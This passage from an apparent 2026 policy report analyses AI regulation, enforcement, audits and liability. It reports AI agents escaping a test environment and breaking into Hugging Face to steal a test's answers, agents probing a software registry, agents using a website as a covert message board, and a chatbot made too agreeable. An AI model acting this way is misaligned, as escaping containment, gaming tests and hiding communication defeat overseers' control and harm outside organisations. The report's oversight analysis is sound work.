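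BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing export restrictions, and the rule does little for AI safety in general. An operator must ask where its customer is based, but not whether the customer has tested its model. An American developer could recklessly train a model in the same data centre without triggering the rule. The rule targets data centres abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States would instead fall under the bill still in Congress.

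### What must data firms and component makers provide?

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk product to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help the maker needs. It covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. Once the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring, the software firm in the loan example will need such an agreement with a company that labels loan files for it or sells it bias-detection software.

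A data firm that works only for the developer appears to have no such duty, because the developer sells a general-purpose model rather than a high-risk product. A firm that labelled most of the model's training data may therefore have no duty under the Act to explain its work, even though a firm that labelled a few thousand loan files for a high-risk product does. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a company that sells a finished data set, since the list doesn't mention data.

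Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, unless they publish a general-purpose model. This is reasonable for a volunteer whose code library ends up in thousands of products, since they earn nothing from those products and could not negotiate with each maker. The maker can read the code but has to do its own testing. Because general-purpose models are excluded from the exemption, their developers cannot avoid an agreement by giving the weights away.

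Copyright gives developers a reason to question their data suppliers even where Article 25(4) does not apply. Developers' EU copyright policies must respect owners' opt-outs, but developers that buy a collection of web pages cannot tell from the text alone whether the seller's software ignored an opt-out notice. The Code of Practice covers web pages that a signatory collects itself or has others collect for it, but it has no specific measure for checking data sets bought ready-made.

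The source of the data can also decide a copyright case in the United States. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) compares two rulings from 2025. In a case against Anthropic, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. In a case brought by Thomson Reuters, another court rejected the fair use defence, partly because there was a market for licensing training data. A careful developer will therefore want a record of each work's source and licence, along with the supplier's promise to pay if the record is wrong.

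Some data owners now sell their data themselves. Cen and colleagues cite an estimate of $70 million for Reddit's agreement with OpenAI. Deals of that size favour rich developers. A small data firm's promise to cover a developer's losses is worth little against a claim over thousands of books.

Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents and found no general duty on developers to inform or credit authors whose work they train on. Developers and data firms hold the evidence of what was used, and an author in the EU normally has only the developer's published summary. Asking data firms to disclose more could create another problem, because they know their customers' secrets. Scale AI, for example, had prepared data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI when Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025.

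### Platforms that host downloadable models

A platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, has almost no duties specific to AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company that developed and uploaded a model is its provider, and storing the files does not make the platform one. The American frontier laws apply to developers, not hosts. US export rules briefly included a category for the weights of certain models, but the November rule formally removed it.

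The EU's Digital Services Act, a general law on online services, does apply to hosts. They must offer a way to report illegal content and can become liable if they know about such content and leave it online, but they have no general duty to search for it. The Act is of limited use against a model without safeguards, because such a model is dangerous but not necessarily illegal.

Requiring platforms to test every uploaded model would be hard to justify. Cen and colleagues mention an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face. If a basic test cost $100, testing all of them would cost $200 million, and most are harmless. It would be much cheaper to require platforms to remove exact copies of a model that a regulator has ordered off the market, and to pass the developer's warnings on to registered users who downloaded it. An uploader could evade removal by changing a few weights, but the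 warnings would still reach people who want to use the model safely.

A platform's security may matter more than its review of uploads. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected. An intruder who replaced a popular model with an altered copy could affect the products of every developer who later downloaded it.

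### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can report large training runs without exposing its customers' business secrets, even though customers object to monitoring on those grounds. It can already use its rental records and the chips' peak speed to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, without opening the customer's files. For the example developer's 169 million chip-hours, that limit is 6×10^26 operations, twice what the developer used.

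The figure does not show what the chips were used for. A developer may rent as many chips to answer its users' questions as to train its next model. Telling the two apart would require a closer look at the developer's activity or a statement from the developer. Asking for a statement is less intrusive, but the developer could lie.

The cost of identity checks depends mostly on how many customers they cover. Tracing the owners of a company that spends $13 million a year on computing costs little compared with that spending, but the same check on a student who rents one chip for an afternoon could cost more than the rental.

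But a threshold set for training runs would miss the hospital attacker. If the attacker runs an altered copy of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the weights fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, which together cost $26 an hour to rent. The developer cannot monitor that copy, so the cloud company is the only business that could know who is using it. Identifying every customer who rents more than a few such chips would give investigators the attacker's name, unless the attacker used a stolen identity. This case supports broad identity checks better than any argument about training does, but the checks would also apply to many researchers and small firms, and they would miss attackers who own their machines.

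Customers can also split their work among operators. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, every operator stays below the November threshold, but together the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about five weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips in separate buildings exchange data slowly. This matters less for work that divides easily, such as generating text for distillation. No operator could detect the pattern from its own records. An agency that received reports from all of them could detect it if the reporting threshold was well below the size of run it was looking for. The agency would then have to protect its list of who is training what, and at what scale, from spies and competitors.

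Customer checks don't cover developers that own their data centres. SpaceX and Google can train on their own machines, so no outside cloud company sees the training run. Reports would have to come from the developers themselves or from whoever sold them the chips.

A cloud company may know who its customer is and how large a training run is, but it still cannot tell what the finished model will do. A duty to prevent harm it cannot foresee would be unfair, and would probably lead the company to read its customers' data or refuse unusual customers. The company can still keep records, report large training runs and stop service when told to.

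A regulator should generally decide whether to stop service, with a right of appeal, because the supplier may own part of the customer or compete with it. Other people may also depend on the account. If the cloud company cut off the software firm, the bank would lose its loan tool the same day.

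## How are the duties checked and enforced?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to take a frontier model off the EU market. Under the American state laws, attorneys general can seek fines but cannot take a model off the market. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would add outside auditors, but none of those audits has started.

### From an information request to a recall

The Future of Life Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) both set out the Commission's powers over model providers. In order of severity, they are:

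| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider meets its duties |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Require compliance or safeguards (Article 93) | For safeguards, after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | In serious cases |
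| Fine the provider (Article 101) | For breaking the Act or for obstructing any of the steps above |

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover. The Commission can request safeguards or a recall, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request.

In the hospital case, the AI Office could ask the developer for its cyberattack tests. If the answers were inadequate, the office could test the model itself, and if the results were alarming, it could require the developer to block certain requests. If blocking didn't work, it could then require the developer to withdraw the model.

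The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows officials evaluating a model to demand access to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. They can demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what they do. This is sensible because a developer that could read the test questions could train its model to pass.

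The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It considers whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months, and the provider of the model being tested can object to the choice. Independent experts may be hard to find, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes one.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings, but only on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and its investigative steps interrupt that period.

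### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that each had the title "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. (His firm represents model providers in the EU.)

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

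The AI Office has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from integrators, and confidential reports from whistleblowers who work with a provider. The software firm in the loan example could use the integrator channel if the developer refused to explain its model's limits. If the firm's complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the firm before closing them.

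A national authority can take up a loan applicant's complaint about a bank's AI tool. If it lacks information about the underlying model, it can get it from the AI Office. It can also ask the Commission to use its powers against the model's developer. But the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Only eight member states had named their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

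The Act's scientific panel can also issue formal alerts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, so an alert needs the support of 31. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

Enforcement may be limited most by a lack of staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. The Next Web puts the unit that enforces the rules on models at 36 people, about one for each company that received a copyright question. A unit that small can read documents and investigate one or two serious cases, but it could hardly test every new frontier model. The Commission will therefore have to rely on what companies and outside evaluators report.

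### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

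Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the OpenAI incident. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that it had found out from a company blog post. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office. The official is probably right that the AI Office was told beforehand, but everyone else in the EU may have learned from the blog post. The official gave no dates, so the statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI reported in time.

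Whether OpenAI had to report at all depends on the law:

| Rule | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on Herbosch's analysis, "without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed | Probably within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not if nobody was hurt, unless a model deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk |
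| New York and Illinois | No, because their laws take effect in 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, if it had been law | Probably within 72 hours, as a loss of control |

Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm that has already happened, such as damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could reasonably argue that it didn't have to report an escape that did no damage, even though such an escape could be just as informative for a regulator.

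In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on two other incidents. According to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. In the second incident, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company.

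If OpenAI's account is correct, the registry incident may well have been too minor to report. But the company is the first to make that judgment, and outsiders heard about this incident from the researchers. If a rule required a short notice whenever a model leaves its test environment, whatever it does next, the company would no longer decide which of these incidents to report.

### What the Commission did next

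The Commission's tone hardened over the autumn. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to fix their problems, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

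OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day.

The later questions were much more specific than those asked in August. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

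Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies would have at least two defences, the first of which is the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be easier to make for a model already on sale in the EU than for an unreleased one, and OpenAI's tests involved at least one unreleased model.

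A company's other defence is timing. The OpenAI break-in happened weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, and during the first-year leeway the Commission had promised signatories of the code. A company could argue that a fine for its conduct in July is retroactive, but that argument wouldn't apply to an incomplete answer in October or a weakness it still hasn't repaired, so the Commission may find those easier to punish.

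If the exemption does cover the incidents, EU law has a serious gap, because the regulator could act against a model that customers use under supervision but not against a more capable one that escapes the laboratory.

### Who chooses and pays the outside checker?

A regulator with 36 people needs help, and the main proposals for providing it differ in how much influence they give the developer over its own inspection.

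| Check | Who chooses and pays | What the checker sees | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators, EU code | The developer chooses and normally pays | The model, including a version with few safeguards | The AI Office sees the results and can intervene |
| The Commission's own evaluation | The Commission appoints the experts | Up to the source code and weights | Required safeguards, withdrawal or a fine |
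| Annual audits, Illinois from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | Evidence of whether it followed its own framework | The attorney general can seek a fine for breaking the framework |
| Annual audits, FRONTIER Act | A large developer hires the auditor | All records, staff and systems the audit reasonably needs | A public summary, and possible fines for breaking the framework |
| Licensed verifiers, FRONTIER Act | A very large developer hires a verifier the government has licensed | The same, and specifically the risks of internal use | Officials get the report directly; an imminent catastrophe goes to the Commerce Secretary |
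| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each of the six companies hires its own | Depends on the engagement | No statutory penalty under the Accord |

In all but one of these designs, the company being inspected chooses its own verifier. Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $10 million a year. If a harsh report drives one away, the verifier loses a third of its income, and it can't easily replace that client because there are so few very large developers.

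The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and doesn't allow the fee to depend on the result. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording of a finished report first. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order a separate assessment to see whether somebody else reaches the same result.

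These are good rules, but letting the Under Secretary assign the verifier and bill the developer would be simpler. The verifier would have no reason to please the developer. Developers would object that an official might send them somebody incompetent, which is a fair worry in a field with few experts. Letting developers reject one candidate would largely address it.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, probably nobody would agree to assess models, because a single pandemic could cost far more than any verifier or insurer could pay. But this protection is so broad that a careless verifier risks little more than losing its licence. A cap on damages would have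 left verifiers with some financial reason to be careful.

Under the bill, auditors and verifiers could see unredacted files and question staff, but a developer could forbid an auditor to take notes or remove documents. That restriction would protect secrets, though it would also make a long technical investigation harder. The bill is unclear about what the government would receive from an audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

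State attorneys general who opt in could receive verifiers' reports and bring their own lawsuits over violations. States would then have some role in enforcement even where the bill displaces their laws.

The verifiers would not start soon. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then need time to license a verifier, and developers would have another year to hire one. The Accord's auditors are due by 31 December 2026, a month before the minimum standards for the internal controls they may have to examine. An early start is useful, but each auditor may have to begin with whatever standards its client prefers.

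### Would these checks have caught the July incident?

An annual audit would have been of little use. An auditor who visited OpenAI in January could not have seen an escape in July. At the next visit, the auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, and a company can follow a framework that barely covers test environments.

External evaluators under the EU code would have had a better chance of noticing that the models were skilled at hacking, but OpenAI was already testing for that. The containment around the test failed, and an evaluator who examines a model through its usual interface learns almost nothing about containment. According to Constantin, the Commission has asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containment to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker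 hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

A licensed verifier would probably have done best. It would assess the risks of internal use, have access to the developer's systems, and report at least every six months. After an escape, it would have to file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that its earlier approval no longer held. It might still have missed the weak point in the test environment before the escape, because the people who built the environment presumably thought it was secure.

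METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, proposes that companies log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Outsiders would investigate the most serious incidents to find the cause, much as investigators do after an air crash. The EU code already requires an analysis of the cause, but the company itself writes it for the AI Office.

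Something like METR's proposal happened in this case. On 26 August, OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation, and two independent research firms published reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found important details that OpenAI had not disclosed. An investigator who depends on the company's goodwill cannot force it to disclose such details, whereas the Commission can demand them and fine the company for withholding them. The most useful arrangement would be for independent specialists to investigate under the Commission's powers. The rules on outside experts already allow this for model evaluations.

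### Do developers keep their commitments?

The best-known check on developers covers voluntary commitments rather than laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scores 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

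The method can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does a great deal without disclosing it. This matters most for security, where companies have good reason not to publish details. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of neglect, but it does mean outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

Openness has not clearly improved since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, although EU law has required a public summary of it for new models since August 2025.

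According to Euractiv, by August 2026 many developers had published only a cursory version of the legally required summary of their training data, or none. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. Some may have an excuse, because the deadline for older models has not passed.

Incident records are harder to compare with the law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Most may have been too minor to report, so the count is better evidence of how often models misbehave than of how often companies break the rules.

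The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI under California's law also remains unresolved. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, arguing that the framework's extra safeguards were meant for models with long-range autonomy and that this model had not shown it. An outsider can't settle the dispute without the test results and an authoritative reading of the framework.

An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. Building this capacity will take years and more staff. Detecting a missing training-data summary takes neither, since anyone can see whether a company has published one. If the Commission doesn't act on breaches this easy to prove, developers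 have little reason to expect it to act on harder ones.

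## Who pays when a model causes harm?

Fines go to the state, so a person harmed by a model usually has to sue for compensation. They must choose a defendant and a legal ground, then find the evidence. Most claims rest on negligence or product liability.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused their loss. Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A wrong answer alone doesn't prove a defect, because nobody can expect a model to be right every time. American courts often also ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, so much of the dispute is again about whether the manufacturer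 took reasonable care.

| Defendant | What the claimant must show for negligence | What the claimant must show for product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It left out a reasonable test, safeguard or warning | The model was defective and made the finished product defective |
| Integrator | It designed or tested its product carelessly | The finished product was defective, even if the fault came from the model |
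| Deployer | It used the product carelessly or ignored signs of a fault | Usually no claim, unless it built or substantially modified the product |

In every case the claimant must also show that the failure caused the harm. This is hardest to show against the developer, because the developer holds the evidence and other companies make decisions between the model's training and the harm.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the legal test is whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, and that the exact way it happened matters much less. This weakens the defence, which developers often raise, that nobody could have predicted what the model did. Now that there are published cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, a company that deploys an agent can hardly claim it had no reason to expect this. Deployers can't shift the blame to the software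 either. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Several defendants can be liable for the same damages. Suppose a court awards a patient €1 million and finds the developer 60 percent responsible and the integrator 40 percent, but the integrator is bankrupt. If each company owes only its share, the patient gets €600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole €1 million from the developer, which is left with a worthless €400,000 claim against the integrator. This protects the patient and also makes the richest company in the value chain the obvious one to sue.

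### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly counts software as a product, which the old rules left open to dispute. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A model released before then stays under the old rules, at least until its developer changes it substantially.

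Suppose a medical device company builds a diagnostic tool on the developer's model, and the tool fails to detect a patient's tumour. The patient can sue the device company as the manufacturer. If a defect in the model made the tool defective, the patient can also sue the developer as the maker of a component, and the two are jointly liable. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the tool's design or the device company's instructions. The hospital is not a manufacturer, so to claim against it the patient would have to prove negligence.

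The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets considerable help. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the tool was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence
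- the tool breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

In technically complex cases, if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, the court must also presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. This lowers the standard of proof, but the company can rebut any of these presumptions.

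The company also isn't liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot for frontier models, because developers will argue that many of their models' failures fit that description. However, the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. States can restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for nearly all products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

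Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software they still control, or from the lack of a safety update for it. A developer that runs a closed-weight model on its own servers controls the model for as long as customers use it.

The directive covers only certain losses:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
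| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss, such as the cost of a refused loan |
| Damage to private property | Property used only for professional purposes, and the defective product itself |
| Loss of private data | Loss of data used for professional purposes |
| Claims by people | Claims by companies for their own losses |

Recital 24 adds that discrimination and privacy breaches do not by themselves create liability under the directive, though other laws may provide compensation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model's weights to attract paying customers would find it hard to use that exclusion.

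Liability for bad advice is less certain because, under Recital 13, information is not a product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the developer could argue that the answer is information, while the patient would argue that the software was defective. The patient's argument seems stronger, since a chatbot generates its answer rather than simply storing someone else's text, but a court will have to decide.

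### Which countries have adopted it?

As of about August 2026, three states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished writing the EU's product liability directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five showed no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. At least four of the 27 states have therefore passed their laws, and some of the other eleven with drafts may have done so since August.

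Austria will probably miss the deadline. Five days before it, the government had not introduced a bill in parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

If a country misses the deadline for putting an EU directive into national law, a claimant there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who loses money because of the delay may have a claim against the state. Neither helps a claimant as much as a right to demand the developer's test results would.

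### What the withdrawn proposal would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people and companies prove claims for any kind of loss that national law recognised, including loss from discrimination. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

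Suppose the software firm in the loan example had neglected its duty to check the tool for bias. An applicant who proved this, and showed that the neglect had probably influenced the tool's output, could have asked the court to presume that the neglect caused the output. A court could also have ordered the firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before the applicant sued.

The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output caused a loss for which national law allowed damages, and national laws differ widely. But the proposal would have helped in the cases that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

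### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two legal grounds, both much older than frontier AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares.

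OpenAI has admitted the break-in, and Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

The remaining claims are allegations. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

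OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. Sharing a problem with other laboratories is a weak defence against a charge of carelessness, since a whole industry can be careless. It may be a better defence against the charge of deception if OpenAI described the problem openly.

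California is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The suit does not seek compensation for Hugging Face's own losses. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the combined maximum penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached. Either way, the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

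A month earlier, eight other states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under consumer protection law. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made the chatbot too agreeable, misled people about its safety, and did not adequately disclose that it could reinforce delusions or give dangerous medical advice. The states seek penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

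The eight states suing OpenAI have some reason to expect a settlement. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety. But other developers rarely learn from a settlement what the law requires of them.

Private claimants have to link the chatbot to a particular injury. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested these allegations at trial.

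The case closest to the hospital attack concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

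Courts have made a few relevant rulings, but mostly on whether a case may continue:

- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a claimant could argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues cite the case for the responsibility of companies behind automated decisions. The court did not find that the software had discriminated.
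- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida federal judge in 2025 let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot and her son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle.

*Garcia* suggests that a company supplying a model may have to defend itself in court when someone else's product causes harm. However, the ruling only allowed the claim to continue and did not decide that the supplier must pay.

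Congress could also write the rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would let state attorneys general sue for damages on behalf of their states' residents. Separate provisions deal with developers' and deployers' liability, a federal right to sue, and the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects online services from many claims over other people's content.

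### A loan wrongly refused

If the applicant in the loan example is refused €20,000 at 6 percent interest and borrows it elsewhere at 9 percent, the loan costs about €1,700 more over five years. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover this loss, even if the tool was clearly defective, because the loss is purely financial.

The applicant's best claim is against the bank. If the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the applicant can sue under equality law, and EU rules shift the burden of proof to the bank once the facts suggest discrimination. Data protection law may also help, including against the software firm. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A claim against the developer would probably fail, because the developer had no dealings with the applicant and many legal systems restrict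 negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Even good statistics may not be enough. In the firm's test, the tool was wrong for 5 percent of the majority and 20 percent of the smaller group. Suppose every error was a refusal of someone who would have repaid. Among 1,000 applicants from the smaller group, the tool would wrongly refuse 200, compared with 50 at a 5 percent error rate. The higher error rate therefore accounts for 150 of the 200 wrongful refusals, or 75 percent.

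An applicant who can show they would have repaid has a good claim in a court that requires proof only that something is more likely than not. Some European courts, including Germany's, require something closer to certainty. The applicant also needs the test results to make this calculation, and hiring an expert to interpret them could easily cost more than €1,700. A group action would spread that cost, if national law allows one for this kind of claim.

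An applicant who is refused a loan through an error in the AI tool may get no compensation if the error involved no discrimination or breach of data protection law, because banks generally have no duty to lend.

### An attack on a hospital

In the hospital case, suppose the attack shuts several hospitals for a week and one patient dies because treatment comes too late. The hospitals lose €20 million, and the patient's family has a claim worth €500,000. The attacker is liable for all of it but is anonymous and probably can't pay.

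The family can sue a hospital for negligence if the hospital ignored basic security. Under the Product Liability Directive, the family can also sue the developer, and the maker of the programming tool if the attacker used one, even if the patient was not a customer. The attacker's crime doesn't reduce the developer's liability, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's act when a defect also contributed to the damage.

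The family would have difficulty proving the defect because there is no agreed measure of a sufficient safeguard. It would be good evidence of a defect if anyone could bypass the safeguard with a single sentence, but not if bypassing it took weeks of skilled work. The family also has to show that the model made a difference, because the developer will say that the attacker could have used another model or done without one.

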